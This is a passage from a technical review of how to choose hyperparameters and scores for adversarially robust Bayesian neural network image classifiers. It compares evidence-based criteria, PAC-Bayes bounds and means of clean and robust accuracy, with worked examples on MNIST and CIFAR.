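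The marginal likelihood favours some kinds of stability. Lotfi and colleagues list rotation invariance among the constraints that can be learned with it, and *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) uses the Laplace estimate for this purpose. But the marginal likelihood favours a constraint only if the labels remain easy to predict. Resistance to small perturbations may not meet this condition, because it can require the network to give up useful features.

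In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that uses only the robust feature is right 95% of the time. If it assigns 95% probability to each prediction, its average log-likelihood is −0.199. A classifier that also uses the fragile features can be right 99% of the time, with an average log-likelihood of −0.056, but its robust accuracy is then at most 19%. Over 1,000 examples, this fragile classifier's likelihood is about 10⁶² times higher. Its extra weights incur a larger Occam penalty, but that penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so with enough data the marginal likelihood is higher for the fragile classifier.

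### Putting the attack into the likelihood

Replacing the ordinary likelihood with the robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues, which mixes clean and worst-case probabilities, does not solve this problem, because maximising the evidence over λ and the training radius always leads back to ordinary training. This conclusion is derived from their definitions and is not a published result.

For one image and one set of weights, the robust likelihood is

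p_clean − (1 − λ) · (p_clean − p_worst)

1. The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so p_worst is at most p_clean. The robust likelihood therefore never falls as λ rises.
2. A smaller radius allows fewer perturbations, so p_worst never falls as the radius shrinks. Wicker and colleagues note this themselves.
3. The likelihood of the whole dataset is a product of such terms, none of them negative, so it never falls either.
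4. The evidence averages this product over a prior that doesn't depend on λ or the radius. It too never falls as λ rises or the radius shrinks.
5. For any fixed approximate posterior q, the same holds for the ELBO, because its first term never falls and its KL term stays the same. Re-optimising q can only raise the ELBO further.

The evidence and the ELBO are therefore highest at λ = 1 or a radius of zero, either of which is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues come close to saying this when they call their attacked ELBO "an even looser lower bound of evidence".

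A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that only two sets of weights are possible, with equal prior probability. The fragile set gives the true label of every image a probability of 0.95, or 0.20 under attack. The robust set gives 0.85, or 0.70 under attack. With ten training images:

| Clean weight λ | Marginal likelihood | Posterior probability of the robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.024 | 99.8% |
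| 0.50 | 0.041 | 95.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.096 | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.398 | 24.7% |

At λ = 0.25, the posterior strongly favours the robust weights, as robust training intends. But the row with the highest evidence is λ = 1, where the posterior favours the fragile weights. Lowering λ makes the model assign probability to attacks that never happened in the training data, which lowers the evidence.

A prior over λ could correct this only if it were so strong that it amounted to fixing λ by hand. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a model is proportional to its evidence times its prior probability (*A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, 2026). With 1,000 images like those in the example, the evidence is about 10¹¹⁰ times higher for λ = 1 than for λ = 0.25, and the prior would have to outweigh that factor.

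The derivation doesn't strictly hold for Laplace's method, because changing λ or the radius also changes the curvature of the peak. The method might therefore select some robustness in a particular case, but only because of approximation error, since the exact integral doesn't favour any.

Choosing the KL weight α by maximising the objective has a similar problem. The KL divergence is never negative, so lowering α never lowers the objective, and the maximum is at α = 0. The airflow study compared prediction errors instead. In networks that also learned a scale parameter, it found that the squared error with the full KL term was about a quarter of the squared error with a tenth of that term.

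### Probabilities that don't sum to one

The comparison between radii is also flawed because the robust likelihood usually sums to less than one over the labels. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can move the probability of the first anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst-case probability of each class is then 0.3, and the two sum to 0.6. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihood sums to 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.7.

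If this happened on all 60,000 MNIST training images, the missing probability would account for about 21,400 units of log-likelihood. This amount changes with the radius, so evidence values at two radii are on different scales. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the prior's normalising constant depends on the hyperparameters, and concludes that a full Bayesian treatment must account for the constant. In the robust likelihood, the missing factor also depends on the weights, so correcting for it would change the posterior as well as the comparison between settings.

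We can make the worst-case probabilities sum to one by dividing each by their total. The derivation above then no longer applies, and the evidence may be highest at a positive radius, but this does not necessarily reflect robustness. Take a linear classifier with two classes that gives the true class a score of 1, and so a probability of 0.73. An attack that can move the score by 2 in either direction lowers this probability to 0.27 and changes the decision. The worst-case probability for the other class is 0.05. After division, the true class gets 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05), or about 0.85, which is higher than the clean probability even though the attack succeeded. For a linear classifier, the division makes every clean prediction more confident, whether it was right or wrong.

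*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* normalises more cleanly, by averaging over a random channel. The averages sum to one as long as the channel doesn't depend on the true label. An attacker who doesn't know the label might push each image away from the class the network predicts. Suppose this lowers the true label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 on images the network gets right, and raises it from 0.1 to 0.4 on images it gets wrong. The likelihood is then higher under attack only if the network gets more than 23% of the training images wrong.

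Even with a properly normalised likelihood, maximising the marginal likelihood would select the attack strength that best explains the training labels. In the framework's model, the labels come from the altered images, but people labelled the unaltered training images. The marginal likelihood gives no information about which attacks to expect later.

### Held-out log-likelihood

Many of the problems with the evidence disappear if we score the trained network on data it hasn't seen. This score, the held-out log-likelihood, is the average log probability that the mean prediction gives to the true label. Sheinkman and Wade describe a leave-one-out estimate for cases where data are too scarce for a validation set. It predicts each example from all the others, and it can reweight the existing posterior samples instead of training a new network for each example. They also warn that a higher test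 log-likelihood doesn't always mean a lower prediction error.

This score can still choose badly on clean data. In the MNIST experiments of *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, the undefended network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.12 on clean images, against 0.22 for the network trained on a mixture of attacks. Lower is better, so the score would have chosen the undefended network, even though it was less accurate both on clean images (96% against 97%) and under PGD (6% against 70%).

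If we measure the log-likelihood under attack, we have to separate the training radius from the test radius. If the two change together, a network trained at a small radius is also tested against weaker attacks. With a fixed test radius, the derivation no longer applies, because λ and the training radius can affect the score only through the trained weights. A network trained at 8/255 can then score higher than one trained at 1/255.

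### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds try to predict the loss on new data from the training data alone. For a loss between a and b and n independent training examples, one version states that, with probability at least 1 − β,

loss on new data ≤ training loss + [KL(q ‖ p) + ln(1/β)] / n + ½ · (b − a)²

Both losses are averages over weights drawn from q. The bound holds for every q at once, as long as we fixed the prior p before seeing the data.

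Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, showed how closely this relates to the evidence. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the q that minimises the bound is the Bayesian posterior, and at that point

n · training loss + KL(q ‖ p) = −log p(D)

Choosing the prior with the lowest bound is then the same as choosing the one with the highest evidence. The derivation for λ and the radius also applies to the bound, so if the loss in the bound changes with the training radius, the bound is lowest at a radius of zero.

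The bound is also often too loose to be informative. The simplest versions don't apply because the negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) points out. If we limit the loss to between 0 and 4, the last term alone is 8, twice the largest possible loss. More data don't reduce this term, so the bound doesn't converge, as *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes. Germain and colleagues give a version that does, in which √n replaces n and also divides the last term. But the q that minimises it is a tempered posterior, which with 10,000 examples gives each one only a hundredth of its usual weight.

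Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, derived bounds of this kind for Bayesian linear regression under attack. In their model the prediction is θ·x, and the attacker can move x by a length of up to ε. The worst move is along θ and shifts the prediction by ε‖θ‖, so apart from a constant the attacked loss is

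(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)² / (2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance

Replacing the negative log-likelihood with this loss gives a robust posterior. With training and test radii of 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary one on all seven real datasets tested. On clean data, the ordinary posterior was better on five of the seven. The differences were small. On the Abalone data, for example, the robust posterior's loss was 1.218 under attack and 1.173 on clean data, compared with 1.254 and 1.159 for the ordinary posterior.

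Sabanayagam and colleagues keep the training radius separate from the test radius in their certificates, as a selection criterion should, but the certificates are still difficult to use for selecting a training radius. One certificate covers equal radii and another covers any pair, and the data-dependent terms are twice as large in the second. A search that used the first wherever it applied would favour equal radii only because the proof is tighter there. They themselves warn that the bounds are not directly comparable.

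The certificates also limit which priors we can compare. With a noise variance of 1/9, five standardised features and a radius of 0.1, the certificate for equal radii requires a prior variance below about 0.011. Another term depends on the length of the true parameter vector, which is unknown outside simulations. The certificates are also bounds for linear regression, so they don't cover the accuracy of a neural network classifier.

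### Choosing the other settings once the threat is fixed

Suppose that we have fixed the kind of attack, the test radius and the relative weight of clean and attacked inputs. The criteria can then help with the remaining settings:

| Setting | Evidence or ELBO | Held-out log-likelihood with a fixed threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | Usable if λ and the training radius stay fixed | Usable |
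| Width and depth | Usable, but Laplace's method penalises the number of weights | Usable |
| KL weight α | Always favours zero | Usable |
| Learning rate and training length | The evidence doesn't depend on them; the ELBO shows how well q has converged | Usable |
| Clean weight λ in training | Always favours 1 | Usable |
| Training radius | Always favours zero | Usable |

In the first row, the robust likelihood still doesn't sum to one, even though λ and the radius are fixed. Its negative logarithm can be treated as a loss, as Sabanayagam and colleagues do with theirs. The loss is then the same for every prior, and a prior that leads to robust weights has higher evidence. The evidence is no longer the probability of the data, but it can still rank the priors. Nobody appears to have tested how well this ranking predicts the robust accuracy of a Bayesian neural network, so it makes more sense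 to use it to narrow down the prior variances and then compare the remaining candidates on held-out data.

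## Combining clean and robust accuracy in one score

Researchers have proposed several scores that combine clean accuracy C and robust accuracy A. The highest-scoring network can depend on which score is used, because the scores give different weight to a one-point gain in robust accuracy.

### The score that expected cost gives

Suppose attackers alter a share π of the inputs that a network receives. An error costs c₀ on a clean input and c₁ on an attacked one. The expected cost per input is then

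(1 − π) · c₀ · (1 − C) + π · c₁ · (1 − A)

The network with the lowest expected cost is also the one with the highest value of

(1 − w) · C + w · A, where w = π·c₁ / ((1 − π)·c₀ + π·c₁)

Decision theory therefore gives a weighted arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy, where w is the weight on robust accuracy. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, w equals π, the fraction of inputs that attackers alter. If attackers alter 1% of inputs and an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, w is about 0.09. At the same attack rate, w reaches 0.5 only if an error under attack is 99 times as harmful.

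Researchers can measure C and A on a test set but can't estimate π from it, because they made the attacked images themselves. How bad an error is depends on its consequences. For errors on clean inputs, Bunzel lists a worse user experience and lost revenue, and suggests that a company might accept a 2-point loss of clean accuracy as an insurance premium but find a model with a 10-point loss unusable. Two companies can reasonably choose different networks from the same accuracies, so the weight is a preference that someone has to state before the search starts.

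Even a rough weight can be enough to decide whether robust training is worthwhile. The table applies the formula to Bunzel's average gaps between robust classifiers and their undefended counterparts, and assumes that the undefended classifiers fail on every attacked image.

| Benchmark and test radius | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Robust training pays if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
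| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 53.4 points | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 46.7 points | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 32.1 points | 0.35 |

With equal costs, the average robust classifier for CIFAR-100 is worth having only if attackers alter more than a third of its inputs.

The formula uses the same π for every network. But attackers may give up on a robust network and concentrate on a fragile one, and then the formula gives robust accuracy too little weight. Attackers may also choose the images where a mistake does the most harm, so c₁ should be averaged over the images they would pick.

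### The arithmetic mean

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) weights accuracy on clean and attacked data by a share π for each, which matches the expected-cost score when all errors cost the same. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) sets both weights to 0.5, which gives the arithmetic mean (C + A)/2, and uses the result to choose which saved version of each network to report.

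The weakness of the arithmetic mean is that an undefended network can score higher than one trained for robustness. In that paper's results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, an undefended network had 65.0% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, for a mean of 32.5%. A network trained with Fair-ARD, a robust training method, had 46.6% clean accuracy and 17.5% under AutoAttack, for a mean of 32.1%.

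That ranking is correct for anyone whose w really is 0.5, although it looks absurd. If half the inputs are attacked and all errors are equally serious, each network is right about a third of the time, and the undefended one slightly more often. The ranking reverses at w = 0.51, so anyone who finds it unacceptable probably wants a higher w.

A related score looks quite different at first. *PushPull-Net* (2024) deals with image corruptions such as noise, not with attacks, but it has the same problem of choosing hyperparameters. It compares each network's clean error E and mean corruption error mCE with those of a baseline, E₀ and mCE₀:

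R = ½ · [ (E₀ − E)/E₀ + β · (mCE₀ − mCE)/mCE₀ ]

The paper describes β = 1 as giving equal weight to accuracy and robustness, and β = mCE₀/E₀ = 2.81 as allowing for the greater difficulty of improving robustness. Substituting the second value cancels mCE₀ and leaves

R = [ (E₀ − E) + (mCE₀ − mCE) ] / (2·E₀)

which ranks networks exactly as the arithmetic mean does. With β = 1, a point of clean error counts as much as 2.81 points of corruption error, so w is 1/3.81, or 0.26. Both choices sound fair, yet one weight is almost twice the other. Percentage improvements over a baseline also make the weight depend on which baseline the researcher picked.

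### Harmonic and geometric means

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that there was "no well-defined metric" for the trade-off and proposed the harmonic robustness score (HRS):

HRS = 2·C·A / (C + A)

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy (C) and adversarial accuracy (A) drops sharply when either is low. In a comparison of architectures trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, DARTS, a network designed by a search program, had 97.0% clean accuracy and 7.1% accuracy under PGD attack, for a score of 13.2. DenseNet-169, designed by hand, had 94.7% and 26.2%, for a score of 41.1. When A is far below C, the score is close to 2A, and clean accuracy hardly affects it.

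For users who care more about one accuracy than the other, they added a preference parameter β:

HRS_β = (β² + 1) · C·A / (β²·C + A)

The score equals C at β = 0 and approaches A as β grows. They also proposed a version that divides the score by the number of parameters relative to a baseline network. This version works poorly for Bayesian networks because mean-field variational inference doubles the number of parameters, which would halve the score even if the accuracies stayed the same.

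To compare these scores with the expected-cost score, we can ask how many points of clean accuracy each would give up for one more point of robust accuracy. The answer is the score's slope in A divided by its slope in C. This ratio is 1 for the arithmetic mean, C/A for the geometric mean √(C·A), and β²·(C/A)² for the harmonic score. For a network with C = 0.90 and A = 0.50:

| Score | Value | Clean points given up for one robust point | Implied w |
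|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Harmonic score, β = 1 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Harmonic score, β = 2 | 0.55 | 13.0 | 0.93 |

Setting β = 1 is therefore not neutral. Since A never exceeds C, the plain harmonic and geometric means give robust accuracy at least as much weight as clean accuracy, and its weight grows the further A falls below C. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, the harmonic score in the table suits a user who considers an error under attack about 320 times as bad as an ordinary error.

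The weight implied by the harmonic mean also changes from network to network, whereas π, c₀ and c₁ describe the deployment and stay the same during a search, so no fixed set of costs produces a harmonic mean. A user could defend the harmonic mean as a rough allowance for attackers who seek out fragile networks, or as a precaution if they know nothing about w.

The harmonic score can rank a network that has learned nothing above an accurate one. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every image the same label has clean and robust accuracies of 10%, so its harmonic score is 0.10. A network with 95% clean accuracy scores less than that if its robust accuracy is below 5.3%. The HMC network that Feng and colleagues tested on MNIST, with 99.3% clean accuracy and 0.6% accuracy under PGD, scores 0.012. A search over prior variances that used the harmonic score at the standard test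 radius could therefore select a prior so narrow that the network learns nothing.

### Two choices in July 2026

Researchers have not settled on one of these means, and two papers from July 2026 used different ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) measured robustness by the arithmetic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) used the harmonic mean because it penalises models that gain clean accuracy by losing robustness. Both papers tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

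The choice affects which method wins. Takahashi and colleagues compared their method, Joint Distillation, with B-MTARD, the method from the 2023 paper that uses the arithmetic mean. Both train a network to imitate two others, one accurate and one robust. From the accuracies on CIFAR-10 we can compute both means:

| Attack | Method | Clean | Under attack | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
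| PGD | B-MTARD | 89.5% | 50.9% | **70.2** | 64.9 |
| PGD | Joint Distillation | 84.0% | 54.8% | 69.4 | **66.3** |
| AutoAttack | B-MTARD | 89.5% | 45.1% | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| AutoAttack | Joint Distillation | 84.0% | 51.9% | **68.0** | **64.2** |

Under PGD, the arithmetic and harmonic means rank the two methods differently. Under AutoAttack, Joint Distillation scores higher on both, because the stronger attack lowers B-MTARD's robust accuracy by twice as many points as Joint Distillation's. A stronger attack doesn't always make the rankings agree. In the 2023 paper's own CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, B-MTARD has 88.2% clean and 47.4% robust accuracy, and RSLAD has 84.0% and 51.0%. B-MTARD leads on the arithmetic mean by 67.8 to 67.5 but trails on the harmonic mean by 61.7 to 63.5. Each paper's method wins under the mean that the paper uses, so readers should recompute the ranking with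 their own weighting of clean and robust accuracy.

### Averaging over attack radii

All of these scores use a single test radius. Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, argue that no single radius can show a network's full robustness and average the accuracy A(ε) over all radii from zero to a limit Θ:

average adversarial accuracy = (1/Θ) · ∫ A(ε) dε, from 0 to Θ

Clean accuracy is the starting point of the curve, A(0), and the average approaches it as Θ shrinks to zero.

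Accuracy averaged over radii from 0 to Θ equals the average radius up to which each image keeps its correct label, capped at Θ and divided by Θ. Suppose Θ is 8/255 and three images keep their correct labels up to radii of 0, 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy is two thirds over the first half of the range and one third over the second, so it averages one half. The average radius is 4/255, which is also one half of Θ.

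Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, use the second form with proven radii. For each test image they find the largest radius, up to a limit, at which interval bounds still prove the right label. A misclassified image counts as zero. They average these radii, divide by the limit to get the average certified radius (ACR), and combine it with clean accuracy in the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff score:

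ART = √(C · ACR)

They chose the geometric mean because its ranking of networks doesn't depend on the units of the radius. Suppose one network has C = 0.80 and ACR = 0.10, and another has C = 0.60 and ACR = 0.25. The arithmetic mean is higher for the first, 0.45 to 0.425. If we measure radii in units half as large, the ACRs become 0.20 and 0.50, and the arithmetic mean is higher for the second, 0.55 to 0.50. The geometric mean is higher for the second in both cases, because the change of units multiplies both scores by √2. This reasoning doesn't apply to a change in the cap on the radius, which also changes how many images reach the cap.

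Nurlanov and colleagues have already used ART for tuning. They varied κ, the share of the clean loss in training, and kept the value with the highest ART on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, their training method had an ACR of 18% and an ART score of 0.37, compared with 9% and 0.26 for the baseline. Clean accuracy enters ART twice, because the ACR also starts from clean accuracy at radius zero.

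Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) criticise the average radius in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, though in practice the number of noisy copies limits how high a p can be proved.

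A classifier that always gives the same answer can provably have an arbitrarily large average certified radius (ACR) if enough noisy copies of each image are used. For example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, this constant classifier can have a higher ACR than a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant classifier's ACR is higher with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), slightly lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It is always higher beyond 200 copies, even though the constant classifier gets half the images wrong.

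Easy images also dominate the average. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high ACR had made networks worse on hard images. They then reached the highest ACR yet on CIFAR-10 by deliberately focusing training on easy images, in part by discarding hard ones.

The cap limits this problem for ART. A constant classifier on ten equal classes has C = 0.10 and ACR = 0.10, so its ART is only 0.10. That is still higher than the ART of a network with 95% clean accuracy and an ACR below about 1%. A search by ART could also raise the score by enlarging the radius on easy images, up to the cap, without improving on hard ones.

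### Counting only useful performance

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, object that an average over radii gives credit for accuracy that is too low to be of any use. A machine that sorts post by reading handwriting, in their example, saves no money once its error rate exceeds 5%. They set a viability threshold τ and count accuracy below it as zero. The expected viable performance (EVP) is

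EVP = ∫ A(ε) dε, from 0 to the radius at which A first falls below τ

EVP comes from a more general formula, the expected performance over a probability distribution of perturbation sizes. It assumes that all sizes up to some large limit are equally likely. If we instead put probability 1 − π on no perturbation and π on one fixed radius, and leave out the threshold, the formula becomes the expected-cost score with equal costs. Choosing a uniform distribution is as much an assumption about attackers as choosing π, and it is a strange one for most uses because it gives unaltered inputs zero probability.

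The limit Θ and the threshold τ both affect the choice. The CIFAR-10 networks from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* show this if we draw straight lines between their accuracies at test radii of 0, 4/255 and 8/255. EVP is measured in accuracy times radius, with the radius in units of 1/255.

| Training radius | Average up to 4/255 | Average up to 8/255 | EVP, τ = 50% | EVP, τ = 70% |
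|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 53.9% | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| 2/255 | 76.3% | 60.6% | 3.83 | 2.29 |
| 4/255 | **77.0%** | 64.0% | 4.32 | **2.55** |
| 8/255 | 74.9% | **64.6%** | **4.60** | 2.36 |

A higher threshold favours a smaller training radius, because the extra accuracy from training at 8/255 comes at test radii where the network is no longer viable. McCoppin and colleagues saw the same effect in their CIFAR experiments with τ = 70%.

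They recommend setting τ from costs and benefits. For users who can't, they suggest a default of 1/K + 0.5·√((1/K)(1 − 1/K)) for K classes, which is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. Few users would call a ten-class network viable at 25%, so the default mainly serves to exclude guessing. It does this well, since a constant classifier on ten equal classes gets an EVP of zero.

Two older scores account for either the level of accuracy or a threshold for useful accuracy, but not both. The accuracy-robustness area (ARA) is the area between the accuracy curve and the level of random guessing, so it excludes accuracy that guessing would achieve, but it has no threshold for usefulness. ROBY is the share of a fixed range of perturbations over which accuracy stays above a threshold. It doesn't depend on how far above the threshold accuracy is, so with a threshold of 70%, accuracies of 71%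 and 95% count the same.

All scores of this kind cost more to compute, because each candidate needs an attack at many radii.

### Redefining the robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the conflict to the definition of robustness. The usual robust error compares the network's prediction at an altered input x′ with the true label probabilities at the original input x:

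usual robust error = E[ max KL( p_true(y|x) ‖ p_network(y|x′) ) ]

Suppose a handwritten digit is a 4 with probability 0.9, and a slightly altered version is a 4 with probability 0.6. The usual error asks for 0.9 at both, so a network that gives the true probabilities everywhere is penalised for being right. Their self-consistent robust error, SCORE, compares prediction and truth at the same point:

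SCORE = E[ max KL( p_true(y|x′) ‖ p_network(y|x′) ) ]

A network that matches the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero and also makes the best possible clean predictions, so SCORE's definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

McCoppin and colleagues list SCORE as a way to combine clean performance and robustness, but it isn't a mean of C and A, and we can't compute it on real images because nobody knows the true probabilities at altered inputs. Pang and colleagues get around this in training by replacing the KL divergence with a proper distance. SCORE then differs from the usual error by at most a constant B, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius:

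|usual error − B| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + B

These bounds are too wide to show which of two similar networks is better. In one artificial problem, B was about 0.12. Two networks with usual robust errors of 0.30 and 0.35 would then have SCOREs between 0.18 and 0.42 and between 0.23 and 0.47, so either could be better. The bounds can still serve as a warning during tuning, because in the same problem SCORE began to rise once training had pushed the usual robust error below B. If the true probabilities don't change within the radius, B is zero and SCORE equals the usual robust error.

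### Measures used for Bayesian networks

Papers on Bayesian neural networks measure robustness in different ways, though they don't seem to say outright that the field lacks a standard measure. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* plots accuracy against a robustness score of one minus the softmax difference, where the softmax difference is the average change in the predicted probabilities under an FGSM attack. This score doesn't measure whether the predicted label changes. With two classes, a fall in the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 lowers the score far more than a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, even though only the second makes the label wrong. A network that outputs the same probabilities for every input gets a perfect robustness score.

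*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) leaves the user to choose the balance between accuracy and robustness, which amounts to choosing w. Based on its MNIST comparison, it favours Monte Carlo dropout for users who want accuracy and are unconcerned about rare cases. For risk-sensitive decisions, it suggests a method that approximates the uncertainty more completely but is somewhat less accurate.

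### A worked choice on MNIST

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* tests nine Bayesian networks and defences on MNIST, using attacks with perturbations of total length up to 2. It reports clean accuracy and accuracy under several attacks, but does not combine them in one score. The three means below use the accuracy under PGD.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | PGD+ | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
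|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| One-step attacks only | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| One-step attacks, half clean | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MIX, a mixture of attacks | **0.97** | 0.70 | **0.87** | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Learned attacks only | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Learned attacks, half clean | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
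| onPure | 0.89 | **0.81** | 0.84 | **0.85** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
| offPure | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The two purification defences, onPure and offPure, leave training unchanged. They treat each incoming image as an altered version of an unknown clean one and average the network's predictions over training images that could have produced the incoming image. Unlike offPure, onPure also uses the incoming image to decide which sampled weights to trust. Both need the whole training set at prediction time.

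Under PGD, only MIX and onPure are on the Pareto front. MIX is at least as good as every other defence except the two purification methods on both accuracies, and onPure beats offPure on both. All three means choose onPure when they weight the accuracies equally. For a general weight, MIX has 0.08 more clean accuracy and onPure has 0.11 more robust accuracy, so MIX wins when

(1 − w) · 0.08 > w · 0.11, or w < 0.42

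MIX has the best harmonic score when β is below about 0.69. If attackers alter one image in ten, w reaches 0.42 when an error under attack counts about 6.5 times as much as an ordinary one. If they alter one in a hundred, an error under attack must count 72 times as much. MIX therefore suits a user who expects few attacks, unless an error under attack would be far worse than an ordinary one. A user who insists on at least 0.95 clean accuracy would also choose MIX. Duesterwald and colleagues similarly search for the most robust network within an accuracy budget.

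The threshold of 0.42 is uncertain because the accuracies are averages over three test sets, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03 for these two defences. If the errors are independent, the threshold has a standard error of about 0.07. Equal weights, under which onPure scores higher, are then little more than one standard error from the threshold.

Under PGD+, MIX has the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack, so it ranks first for every weight. The PGD result should still take precedence, because every attack gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy and PGD gives the lower estimate in all nine rows. This version of PGD+ uses only 25 of its 50 steps to make the decision wrong and the other 25 to target the network's uncertainty, whereas PGD uses all 50 on the decision. The undefended network's accuracy is 0.53 under PGD+ and 0.06 under PGD. PGD+ overestimates robust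 accuracy by 17 points for MIX but only 3 for onPure, which reverses their ranking.

The same reasoning is a reason for caution about onPure. A single attack step lowers its accuracy to 0.83, and 50 steps lower it only to 0.81, compared with 0.86 and 0.70 for MIX. The small difference between onPure's results at 1 and 50 steps may reflect real robustness, or the gradient through the purification step may give PGD little useful information. If a stronger attack lowered onPure's robust accuracy below 0.70, MIX would score higher at every weight. It would be sensible to test onPure with an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, before choosing it based on these numbers.

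## Scores that use the network's predicted probabilities

Many people choose Bayesian networks for their uncertainty estimates, which accuracy does not measure. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.40 lowers accuracy as much as one given with 0.99, although a user who saw the probabilities might have caught the first. Several measures use the probabilities themselves or the agreement between sampled networks. Not all of these are useful for tuning, because some do not rank a working network above one that has learned nothing.

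### Whether each sampled network or their average must be safe

In their 2023 work on certification, Wicker and colleagues define two kinds of robustness for a Bayesian network. Probabilistic robustness at an input x is the posterior probability that a single sampled network is safe everywhere within the attack radius:

P_safe(x) = Prob( f(x′, θ) is safe for every x′ within ε of x ), with θ drawn from the posterior

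An image has decision robustness if the network's decision, based on its mean prediction, is safe for every such x′. If "safe" means that the decision is the true label, the robust accuracy A is the share of test images with decision robustness.

The two can disagree in both directions. Take two classes and two posteriors, each consisting of three equally likely sets of weights. The table gives the probability of the true class under every perturbation that does any harm:

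| Posterior and perturbation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | correct |
| A, second | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | correct |
| A, third | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | correct |
| B, first | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 | wrong |

Each network in posterior A has a perturbation that fools it, so the posterior's probabilistic robustness is 0, yet no perturbation changes the posterior's decision. In posterior B, two of the three networks are safe, so its probabilistic robustness is 0.67, but the attack still changes the posterior's decision.

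Decision robustness is normally the right choice for tuning, because the network's decision is based on its mean prediction. Probabilistic robustness would suit a system that draws one set of weights for each prediction and faces an attacker who knows which weights were drawn. If "safe" again means the true label, the average probabilistic robustness over the test images equals the average robust accuracy of the individual sampled networks.

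### Estimating the share of safe networks

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* estimates probabilistic robustness by sampling. The program draws a set of weights, checks whether the resulting ordinary network is safe around the image, and records a 1 or a 0. The average of these records is the estimate. To come within t of the true value, except with probability γ, it needs

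n > ln(2/γ) / (2t²)

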